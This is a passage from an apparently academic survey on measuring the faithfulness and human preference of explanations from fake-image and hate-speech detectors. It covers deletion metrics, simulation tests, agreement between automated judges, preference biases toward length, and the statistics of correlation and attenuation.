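The trained Qwen model has the highest EntityScore and EvidenceScore of any model on both sets of images, and its 0.464 on familiar images is close to the human 0.50. This is weaker evidence of human-level accuracy than it looks. Each test set contains 10,000 fakes, but people wrote only 2,000 explanations for the whole collection, so models must have written most of the references. The trained Qwen learned from explanations produced by the same process, so it can score well by learning which flaws those models usually mention. It also started from the same model that does the scoring. The human 0.50 is not a ceiling either, because a model that imitates one source of references can agree with that source more closely than two people agree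 with each other.

### Why text similarity hardly moves

BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word in the other whose language-model representation is most similar, then averages the similarities. On new images, the trained Qwen's EvidenceScore fell by 40 per cent and its EntityScore by 23 per cent, but its BERTScore by only 8 per cent.

Explanations of fake images share most of their vocabulary, describing lighting, texture, edges and shadows as unnatural or inconsistent. "The lettering on the sign looks inconsistent with the scene" and "The shadow on the pavement looks inconsistent with the scene" differ in only a few words, but those words determine whether the explanation is right. BERTScore averages over all the words, so the matching ones keep the score up. No model in the study scores below 0.55 for its detailed explanations.

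BERTScore can rank models misleadingly. Among the seven models tested on familiar images without extra training, InternVL had the second-highest BERTScore but the lowest scores for entities and evidence.

Some of the drop in the trained Qwen's scores on new images probably comes from wrong verdicts. Its detection F1 fell from 94 to 33, so it must have called many fakes real, and an explanation of why an image looks real can hardly match a reference that lists its flaws. This makes the small change in BERTScore more worrying, because many of the explanations now support the opposite conclusion.

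### Deleting what the explanation names

To measure faithfulness, researchers have to involve the detector. The usual method is to change the part of the input that the explanation names and run the detector again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for explanations that highlight words. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m(x) the probability that the model gives to its original verdict. Then

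comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a detector gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hate speech, and the explanation highlights two words. Deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Deleting everything else lowers it only to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the verdict depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words were almost enough by themselves to produce the original probability. Either value can be negative. Negative sufficiency means the detector gave a higher probability for the highlighted words alone than for the full post.

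Methods such as LIME score each word rather than highlighting some of them. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring words in steps, from 1 to 50 per cent of the text, and average the results. They also delete random words for comparison. On FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether a source text supports or refutes a claim, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest gave a comprehensiveness of 0.212. Ranking words by attention, the weights that a neural network uses to combine information from different words, gave 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 from random deletion.

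Deletion creates texts unlike anything in the detector's training data. The detector's confidence may fall because the evidence it relied on is gone, or only because the sentence is broken. The same problem arises with images, where painting over a road sign can leave editing traces that a detector picks up.

The measures also need a limit on how much of the post an explanation can highlight. An explanation that highlights the whole post has a perfect sufficiency of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness, but the reader learns nothing from it. Free-text explanations are difficult to test for another reason, since someone has to translate them into a change to the input. This is easy for "The lettering does not form words", but testing "The tone is impersonal" requires rewriting the passage, which will probably change other things about it too.

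### Overlap with words that people highlighted

Another popular measure compares the detector's highlights with highlights made by people. *HateXplain* (2020) introduced the first hate speech dataset to include them. As *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes, its annotators label each post and mark the words relevant to their judgement. If a person marks four words, the detector's explanation marks five, and three of these match, the overlap is three of the six words marked by either, or 0.50.

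Overlap with annotators' highlights measures agreement with human reasons, not faithfulness, because the highlights would be the same for any detector. Suppose a detector flags posts whenever they mention a particular minority. A faithful explanation would highlight the group's name, while the annotators might highlight the insult next to it. The explanation would then have no overlap with their highlights, even though a moderator could see from it what is wrong with the detector.

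DeYoung and colleagues applied attention and LIME to the same trained model on each of seven datasets, so the two methods can be compared directly. Attention agreed better with human highlights on five datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all seven. A developer who chose the method that agreed better with people would therefore have chosen the less faithful one on five of the seven datasets.

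Results from hate speech detectors are similar. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained several detectors on HateXplain and used their attention weights as explanations. The detector with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.479, scored only 0.141 on overlap, while another scored 0.417 on comprehensiveness and 0.539 on overlap. Comprehensiveness depends on the detector as well as on the explanation, so this comparison between detectors is less direct than the one between attention and LIME.

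Overlap is also easy to train for. One of the two main training methods that Muscato and colleagues tested adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective when the model's attention differs from the human highlights, and multiplies that penalty by ten. This makes the attention resemble human reasoning, whether or not the model's verdict depends on that attention.

The human standard is not very stable, either. Agreement on highlights in HateXplain is 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Some of the variation arises because annotators label the same post differently. For one post about immigration, the annotator who labelled it offensive highlighted "idiot", and the two who labelled it hate speech did not. Posts labelled normal have no highlights, as *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text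 Classifiers* (2024) notes, so overlap cannot be used to assess the explanation when a detector correctly lets a post through.

Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of highlights in forty posts by judging whether the prediction would probably change if the highlighted words were removed. The raters were guessing the comprehensiveness score, which a program could have computed by removing the words. They saw only the post, the highlights and the predicted label, so they had no evidence about the detector beyond that one label. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. For a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, three raters gave the highlights 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, one gave 3 and one gave 2.

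### Predicting the detector's verdicts

A simulation test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the detector will do. In forward simulation, participants study some inputs with the detector's verdicts and explanations, then predict its verdicts on new inputs without seeing explanations. A control group does the same but never sees explanations. If the control group predicts 70 per cent of verdicts correctly and the group given explanations predicts 75 per cent, the explanations account for only the five-point difference. The control group is necessary because people can often predict a good detector's verdicts by judging for themselves whether a picture is fake. For the same reason, the new inputs should include some that the detector gets wrong.

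In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input with the detector's verdict and explanation, then predict the verdict on an altered version. For the street picture, the explanation might be that the lettering on the sign does not form words. Participants who believe this will expect the detector to return "real" once the sign is painted over. If the detector relied on an up-sampling pattern instead, it will still return "fake", and the wrong prediction shows that the explanation was unfaithful. The test is less fair to an explanation that names one of several cues, because the sign may have contributed to the verdict even if the other cues are enough to keep it at "fake".

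*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two probabilities that can be measured without human participants. In its example, a model identifies the habitat in a photograph and explains the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation also gets the answer "savannah". Sufficiency is the probability that another photograph containing a zebra gets that answer, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree. Unlike the quantity that *ERASER* calls sufficiency, this one is calculated from complete, ordinary inputs, so it avoids the problem of broken texts.

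Explanations can be perfectly consistent without showing how a detector reached its verdicts. If a detector explained every "fake" with "This looks artificial" and every "real" with "This looks natural", anyone could recover the verdict from the explanation. A forward simulation test should therefore hide the explanations when participants make their predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, because its shares always add up to the model's output minus a constant. This shows only that the output can be recovered from the shares.

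Dasgupta and colleagues' version of sufficiency needs a baseline. If a detector calls 95 per cent of pictures with garbled signs fake, that means little if it also calls 95 per cent of all pictures fake. The result also depends on which inputs the detector receives. They point out that an explanation of an animal classifier can safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

If people's predictions do not improve in a human simulation test, the explanations may be unfaithful, or they may be faithful but too complicated to use. An improvement is therefore better evidence than a failure. Schoenegger and colleagues tried forward simulation and a pointing game on detectors of machine-written text. The pointing game checks whether an explanation points to a part of the input already known to matter.

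### When faithfulness measures disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both widely accepted, but they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a small constructed model. The model takes four features, which we can think of as words, and gives the full input a score of 20. Each explanation names two of the words.

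| Words named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |

The best explanation by sufficiency names words 2 and 3, while the best by comprehensiveness names words 3 and 4. The explanation that names words 1 and 2 comes last on both measures but scores best on a third accepted measure, infidelity. Infidelity here compares the importance number an explanation gives each word with the drop in score when that word alone is removed. The drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1, and this explanation gives exactly those numbers.

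The rankings differ because the effect of removing one word depends on which others remain. Removing word 3 or word 4 alone lowers the score by only 2 points or 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Similarly, a post may contain two slurs, either of which is enough for the verdict. An explanation that highlights only one of them has excellent sufficiency but comprehensiveness close to zero, because the other slur keeps the verdict in place.

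Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. Highlighted words could mean that the verdict depended on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Faithfulness requires the claim to be true of the model, but what the highlighting means depends on how people use the explanation.

They illustrate this with credit denials, for which US lenders must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score together, but none separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects, such as SHAP, gives 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that has room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use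 wrongly, correcting it would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. The notice therefore divides responsibility accurately but is a poor guide to what the applicant should check.

Whether preference "fails to track faithfulness" can depend on how faithfulness is measured. If raters prefer the explanation that highlights words 2 and 3 to the one that highlights words 3 and 4, a researcher who measures comprehensiveness will report that they chose the less faithful explanation, while one who measures sufficiency will report the opposite from the same ratings of the same model. Researchers who report either result should therefore state which measure they used and why it fits what readers take the explanation to mean. A person whose post was removed will probably take it to mean that the post would have stayed up without the highlighted words, which favours comprehensiveness.

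The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. When DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention, both measures favoured LIME on every dataset, so a mismatch with human highlights there does not depend on which measure is used. Across the detectors that Muscato and colleagues trained on HateXplain, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a correlation of −0.52. Because low sufficiency is good, detectors that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, although their paper calls this relationship a trade-off.

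The results changed more when Muscato and colleagues altered the procedure by calculating a soft version of sufficiency, which dims each word according to its weight instead of deleting it. Its correlation with the ordinary version was −0.46, so detectors that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With only about ten detectors, correlations of this size could be due to chance, but it is still risky to rely on a single version of a single measure.

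### Two automated judges that agree 94 per cent of the time

Simulation tests with people are slow, so developers sometimes use language models to check explanations. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that combines 22 features, including sentence length, punctuation and the score of another neural detector. SHAP calculates each feature's share of the verdict, and a language model from Google's Gemma family turns the shares into a short explanation. Two other language models, a smaller Gemma model and a Qwen model, then checked whether 500 such explanations matched the numbers given to the first model. An explanation passed only if it met all five criteria, such as reporting the values correctly and adding no unsupported claims.

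Gemma passed 98.6 per cent of the explanations. Qwen passed 94.5 per cent of the 454 for which it returned a usable answer. On those 454, the judges agreed 93.8 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.103. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Gemma passed | Gemma failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen passed | 424 | 5 |
| Qwen failed | 23 | 2 |

Both figures are correct. Two judges who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if they choose their few failures at random. Here chance would produce agreement on 93.1 per cent of explanations. The judges exceeded that by 0.7 percentage points out of a possible 6.9, a ratio of about 0.10. Of the 30 explanations that at least one judge failed, both judges failed two.

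The low kappa means that the judges' agreement is very weak evidence that they can recognise a bad explanation, but it does not show that the explanations were bad. Kappa is also unstable when failures are so rare. If three more of Gemma's seven failures had coincided with Qwen's, kappa would have been about 0.30. A better test would insert known errors into some explanations, for instance by reversing the direction of a feature, and count how many each judge catches.

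Another result in the same study casts doubt on the failures. Qwen flagged about 5 per cent of explanations for getting the direction of a feature wrong, presenting evidence for a human author as evidence for a machine or the reverse. An ordinary program that checked directions found no such errors in the 500 explanations. Either most of the errors Qwen flagged were false alarms, or the program checked something simpler, such as whether each feature appeared in the right list, and missed errors in the sentences themselves. Gemma's lenient ratings are also open to question, because it was judging explanations from a larger model in its own family.

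Even perfect judges would have tested only whether the text matches the SHAP numbers, not whether those numbers describe what the verdict depended on. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that the numbers add up to the detector's output almost exactly, but SHAP values do so by design. Their interface lets users subtract a feature's share from the score, and displays a warning that this does not rerun the detector without the feature. One of the most influential features is itself the score of the other neural detector, so an explanation can report it accurately without explaining why that detector gave that score.

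## The argument from preference to accuracy and the designs that test it

When developers report that people prefer their detector's explanations, readers tend to conclude that the explanations are accurate. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Raters can observe what would make an explanation accurate.
2. They check it before they choose.
3. Accuracy affects their choice more than length, detail, fluency or agreement with their own opinion of the input.
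4. The result carries over to other raters and other inputs.

"Accurate" can mean factually correct or faithful, and a premise may hold for one and fail for the other.

### What raters can observe

Raters have all the evidence they need to judge claims about visible facts. For example, anyone who looks at the road sign in the street photograph can see that its letters spell nothing. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* takes a stronger position and calls human judgement "the only viable gold standard" for explanations of fake images, on the grounds that no fully objective metric exists. This position has some merit. Reference explanations leave out real flaws, and a count of true statements gives full credit to an irrelevant remark about vehicles and pedestrians, so somebody still has to decide whether a remark is a good reason to think the image is fake.

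The questions "Which explanation is better?" and "Does the lettering in an image form words?" both rely on human judgement, but another person can verify only the answer to the second. So human judgement may be the only standard for an explanation's overall quality, and preference may still be a poor measure of whether its statements are true.

It is harder to argue that raters can observe faithfulness. They usually see only the input, the verdict and the explanation, which can all be the same whether the detector relied on a road sign or on an up-sampling pattern. At best, they can use indirect evidence. If the explanation mentions a dog and the input contains no dog, the detector probably didn't rely on one, although a faulty component can "detect" things that are absent.

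When a person explains a decision, we normally assume that the explanation reflects how they made it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that users make the same assumption about AI explanations. Users who rate an explanation highly may therefore be assuming that it is faithful.

Raters who cannot see the model can still compare the explanation with their expectations. Herman (2017) raises this concern in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* and distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. If users misunderstand how the model works, human evaluation can reward explanations that match their misunderstanding. For example, users who believe that fakes always have inconsistent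 shadows might prefer an explanation that cites shadows, regardless of what the detector uses. Herman expects the problem to grow because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score well.

This position paper reports no experiment, so it describes a mechanism without estimating its strength. Herman would still keep some persuasion, since an explanation that nobody can follow is of little use, and proposes producing the explanation in two steps. Researchers first fit the most faithful explanation they can and measure its faithfulness without human raters. They then adapt it for readers, for instance by cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten. Because the steps are separate, researchers can measure how much faithfulness is lost in the simplification.

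### Whether raters check

There is decent evidence that paid raters read what they rate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers evaluate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, mostly written by language models. As an attention check, they sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters gave the mismatched response the lower score more than 97 per cent of the time. The annotation tool for *RewardBench* had a hidden timer, and the researchers discarded judgements made in under fifteen seconds.

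Checking a text's facts takes much more work than reading it, though. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. One group of crowd workers, told to consult Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers also marked a sample of the texts to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the percentage of texts that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding texts in which the model refused to answer.

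| Requested style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowd workers' rate was 57 per cent of the researchers' rate for cautious texts, 21 per cent with no instruction and 9 per cent for assertive texts. The researchers checked 300 texts across five styles, about 60 per style, so their figures are rough. They also concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But a gap between 2 and 25 per cent is too large to attribute to the sample size.

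First impressions seem to explain part of it. Raters marked the mismatched responses as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true and they had been told to judge facts without regard to the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion and then find errors that fit it.

Explanations of images are easier to check than these texts were, because the photograph is on the same screen and looking at a road sign takes a few seconds. Raters probably check an explanation that makes one claim about one object. They are less likely to check all ten claims in a long paragraph, or to open every document that a misinformation detector cites.

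### What affects the choice

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for the idea that accuracy drives preference. Li and colleagues studied rationales, the written reasoning a language model gives for an answer, using existing human choices between pairs of responses. The data covered 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, and 80 reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions. Three language models scored the rationales on twelve attributes, including correctness, completeness, conciseness and plausibility, and the three lead researchers also scored a random sample. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict the human choices from the scores and used SHAP to find which attributes contributed most to its predictions.

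Two datasets and four sets of scores produced eight rankings of the attributes. Only correctness reached the top five in all eight. Completeness did so in seven and plausibility in five. If people chose mainly by style, correctness should not have predicted their choices so consistently.

This result may not extend to detectors. A maths rationale contains the whole argument, and someone who knows the right answer can reject a rationale that reaches a wrong one without checking the steps. Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right regardless of truth, and in GPT-4o's scores it was the most influential attribute on both datasets. Correct rationales also tend to sound right, so it is difficult to separate the influence of plausibility from that of correctness. Length was not among the twelve attributes, so the analysis doesn't compare its influence with that of correctness.

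Medicine provides a more direct comparison. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed choices by clinicians who compared two language-model answers to a clinical question and scored both from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy. In 5,164 comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less accurate only 2.1 per cent of the time. The accuracy scores were equal in another 36.9 per cent, so when they differed, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more accurate about 97 per cent of the time.

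To compare influences on the choice, they fitted logistic regressions that predicted it from different groups of features. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and approaches 1 as its predictions become certain and correct.

| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
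| Refusing or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features outweigh safety. The difference is small, and the label "surface" is debatable, because leaving out a warning sign makes a clinical answer incomplete and possibly dangerous. The two main groups also overlap, since 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than 0.731. Accurate answers were often clear and complete as well. The 97 per cent also needs some caution, because the same clinician chose the answer and scored it, and may have rated the accuracy of a preferred answer generously.

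Experiments that change the style or length of a text provide better evidence against the premise. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive one group of raters found a response and the quality score that another group gave it. This does not establish that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers might also sound more assertive. But when the researchers predicted overall scores from ten types of error, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did, which counts against the premise either way.

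*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations. Participants read a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were most confident in the answer after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident when there was no reasoning.

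The extra text in long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Participants' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the version without reasoning. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so better information about which answers were correct existed.

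The experiment made the task harder than usual, because the explanations expressed high, medium or low confidence regardless of how confident the model was. With ordinary explanations the AUC was about 0.6. Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge of the questions. They judged whether the answer was right, which is closer to judging a detector's verdict than to judging the statements in its explanation. Still, raters who cannot verify a detector's verdict are in much the same position as these participants.

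The best case for preference probably comes from experts, whose judgments are harder to dismiss as uninformed and who may recognise qualities that nobody thought to put on a checklist. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers evaluated legal documents that a language model had written to three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two documents, 66.9 per cent of their choices matched the intended order. When they scored documents against an expert checklist, the scores matched that order only 54.2 per cent of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long.

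But the better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which document was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that applied to all the choices, lawyers comparing documents of equal length would match the intended order about 56 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that this may not all be bias, because careful legal work covers more exceptions and so needs more words.

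A rater's own opinion of the input can also affect which explanation they prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of preference. If one explanation argues that a photograph is real and the other that it is fake, a rater who already thinks it is fake may choose the second for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by having raters compare explanations of the same verdict. *RewardBench*, where the two verdicts could differ, cropped the images to make the right answer harder to guess and encouraged annotators to look past the one-word verdict.

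### What one biased choice is worth

Even when accuracy influences raters, their choice may be only weak evidence of it. Suppose raters compare a longer explanation with a shorter one, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the more accurate one. Raters pick the longer explanation 85 per cent of the time when it is more accurate and 75 per cent of the time when it is less accurate.

Out of 200 such pairs, the longer explanation is more accurate in 100, and raters pick it in 85 of those. They also pick it in 75 of the other 100. They therefore pick it 160 times in all, and it is the more accurate one in 85 of the 160, or 53 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

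P(longer is more accurate | raters pick it) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.53

When raters choose the longer explanation, the probability that it is the more accurate one rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. They choose it 85 per cent of the time when it is more accurate and 75 per cent when it is less accurate, a ratio of only 1.13. A choice against this bias is more informative. Raters pick the shorter explanation 40 times, and it is the more accurate one in 25 of them, or 62.5 per cent.

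Adding raters and taking a majority vote makes the preference less informative about accuracy. If three raters choose independently at these rates, a majority for the longer explanation raises the probability to 52.7 per cent, and with eleven raters to 50.8 per cent. A large group almost always votes for the longer explanation, whichever one is accurate, so its vote carries almost no information.

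The size of the majority is still informative, because about 85 of 100 raters would pick the longer explanation in one case and about 75 in the other. But to use that difference, a researcher has to know both rates, which requires an independent measure of accuracy.

Pooling raters' choices removes random mistakes but preserves the tendencies they share, including a preference for length. When Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' choices on each task into a ranking, the rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, although only two thirds of the individual choices were right.

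For the same reason, agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy. If raters picked the longer explanation 99 per cent of the time when it was more accurate and 98 per cent when it was not, any two would agree on 97 per cent of pairs, yet each would pick the more accurate explanation only 50.5 per cent of the time. Two annotators for *RewardBench* agreed 98.3 per cent of the time when both named a winner. On a test of 100 pairs, that works out at one disagreement in about 60 such pairs. The annotators had instructions not to reward length for its own sake and may well have followed them, but the agreement figure would look the same if they had not.

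### Other raters and other inputs

The lawyers' results were stable in some respects. With any one lawyer removed, between 66.1 and 67.5 per cent of choices still matched the intended order, and choices did better than the checklist among both junior and senior lawyers. A developer might reasonably expect similar lawyers to give similar results on similar documents.

Changes in the population are riskier. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that judge other models' responses, human raters favoured longer responses most often in Hindi, where they picked the longer one as more relevant 85.6 per cent of the time. A preference for length that is mild in one language may therefore dominate in another.

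The relation between preference and accuracy can also depend on the length of the response. In the clinical study, the rank correlation between clinicians' preference for a model and the accuracy of its answers was 0.62 for short responses and 0.01 for long ones. The exact values mean little because they come from about a dozen models that did not all answer the same questions. Still, a developer who tested only short explanations would not learn that the correlation might be weaker for long ones.

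Fake images change with each new generator. As visible flaws become rarer, raters can check less of the relevant evidence. A study that found a close match between preference and factual correctness on images from 2022 could therefore fail to replicate on current ones, even if the same raters worked just as carefully.

### Designs that test the premises

The studies that bear on the argument use four basic designs.

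| Design | What researchers record | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | Choices or ratings | Which explanations people like, and whether other raters agree | Whether those explanations are accurate |
| Parallel scoring | Preference and a separate accuracy score for the same explanations | Whether preferred explanations are more accurate | Whether accuracy caused the preference |
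| Planted errors | Reactions to versions that differ in a known fact | Whether raters notice a false statement and penalise it | Whether they would notice the errors that detectors really make |
| Simulation before and after | Predictions of the detector's verdicts without and with explanations, plus ratings | Whether highly rated explanations help people predict the detector | Whether the statements are true of the input |

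Measuring preference alone leaves the first three premises as untested assumptions. Repeating the measurement with new raters or inputs tests whether the preference holds for them, which is only part of what the fourth premise requires.

In parallel scoring, one group of people should provide the preferences and another the accuracy scores. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had just checked the same responses for errors, and from others who had not. Almost every category of error correlated more strongly with the overall scores from the people who had checked for errors. A study that asks raters to check facts and then state a preference will therefore overestimate how much factual accuracy matters to people who only state a preference.

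Planted errors allow a causal conclusion because the researcher changes one statement and keeps the rest of the explanation the same. To compare the effects of accuracy and length, the researcher has to vary both. For the street photograph, this requires four explanations: a short and a long one about the garbled sign, and a short and a long one about the supposedly inconsistent shadows. If most raters choose the sign explanation when the lengths are equal, but choose the long shadow explanation over the short sign explanation, they evidently noticed the error but gave more weight to length.

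Simulation is the only one of these designs in which people's answers depend on what the detector does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes counterfactual simulation and measures an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves an observer's predictions. If participants also rate each explanation, researchers can check whether higher-rated explanations improve predictions more.

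*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) combines the designs. The study constructed explanations of a simulated AI system with a known decision rule, made some less correct than others, and had participants predict the system's decisions. Because the rule was known, the study didn't have to estimate faithfulness from a trained model. Participants' own ratings correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

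### Correlations between explanations and between systems

Studies that collect both preference and accuracy usually report a correlation, and its size can depend on what the researchers correlate. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the two standard formulas. For an item-level correlation, researchers take one input at a time, correlate the two scores across the systems that responded to it, and average over the n inputs:

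r(item) = (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the two sets of scores for input i, and C is the correlation. For a system-level correlation, they first average each system's scores over all inputs and then correlate the averages:

r(system) = C(X̄, Ȳ)

In this invented example, three systems explain the same two images. Accuracy is the number of true claims out of ten, and the rating is an average on a five-point scale.

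| System | Image 1: accuracy | Image 1: rating | Image 2: accuracy | Image 2: rating | Average accuracy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 4.0 | 8 | 2.0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| C | 9 | 3.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.0 |

The correlation between the system averages is 1, but within each image it is only 0.14. Raters gave system B's explanation of image 1 the highest rating although it was the least accurate, and its explanation of image 2 the lowest rating although it was the most accurate. A developer could use these ratings to choose a system, but a moderator could not use them to decide which explanation of a particular image to believe.

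Gaps of this kind occur in practice. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) discusses BLEU, a program that scores machine translations by their overlap with human ones. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across individual segments. System-level correlations also use few data points. With three systems, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of exactly matching the accuracy ranking.

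A weak correlation between preference and accuracy across models can hide a strong link within individual comparisons. In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians nearly always chose the answer they had scored as more accurate, yet preference and average accuracy have a correlation of only about 0.12 across the twelve models with both figures published. The mix of tasks may explain much of this. Some models more often faced hard cases with images, such as electrocardiograms, where 87 per cent of responses failed on accuracy. A model tested on those cases gets a low average but can still win comparisons against models that did even worse on them. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence that clinicians ignore accuracy.

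Conclusions about length also depend on the level of analysis. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six language models grade answers against a list of criteria. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But one family of writing models produced answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). Within a question, the longer answers apparently covered more of the criteria. A correlation between length and preference therefore does not establish a bias towards length, so experiments that change the length are more convincing.

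### How unreliable measures weaken a correlation

A low correlation can also result from noisy measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects stable differences between explanations, as opposed to chance. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of preference × reliability of accuracy)

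Unreliable measurements weaken an observed correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between preference and factual correctness is 0.80, the preference ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.6. The study will find a correlation of about 0.80 × √0.30, or 0.44. A reader might conclude that raters care only moderately about accuracy, when much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from measurement error.

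Averaging the ratings of more people reduces this problem. If the 0.5 is the reliability of a single rater, the average of five such raters has a reliability of 0.83, and the expected correlation rises to 0.57. It stays below 0.80 because the accuracy scores are no more reliable than before. A study that reports a weak correlation should therefore also report the reliability of both measures.

Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. If every rater favours longer explanations, the ratings will be highly consistent, and the formula will count that consistency as reliability. If the people or the automated judge that score accuracy also favour longer explanations, the errors in the two measures are no longer independent. The observed correlation between preference and accuracy may be higher than the true one, because both sets of scores partly measure length.

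Nor can extra raters settle which measure of faithfulness to use, a choice that can reverse a ranking, as Shanklin and colleagues proved.

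## Preference studies of explanations for fake images

Several groups that build fake-image detectors, or datasets for training them, report that people prefer their explanations to those of other systems. Most of these studies measure only preference, but their tables and appendices describe who wrote the explanations and sometimes include the detectors' accuracy, which allows some checks.

### How large the preferences are

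Kuckreja and colleagues ran a user study for DeepfakeJudge, their framework for producing and scoring explanations of fake images. Ten participants viewed 20 images and picked the best of four explanations for each. The explanations came from the DeepfakeJudge dataset, an older dataset called SIDA, and two general vision-language models, Qwen-3-VL-235B and GPT-4o-mini. By majority vote, DeepfakeJudge won 14 images, Qwen won 4, and SIDA and GPT-4o-mini won 1 each.

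Kuckreja and colleagues tested the lead over Qwen on the 18 images that one of these two won. If both had been equally likely to win each image, the probability of 14 or more wins for DeepfakeJudge would be

[C(18,14) + C(18,15) + C(18,16) + C(18,17) + C(18,18)] / 2^18 = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015

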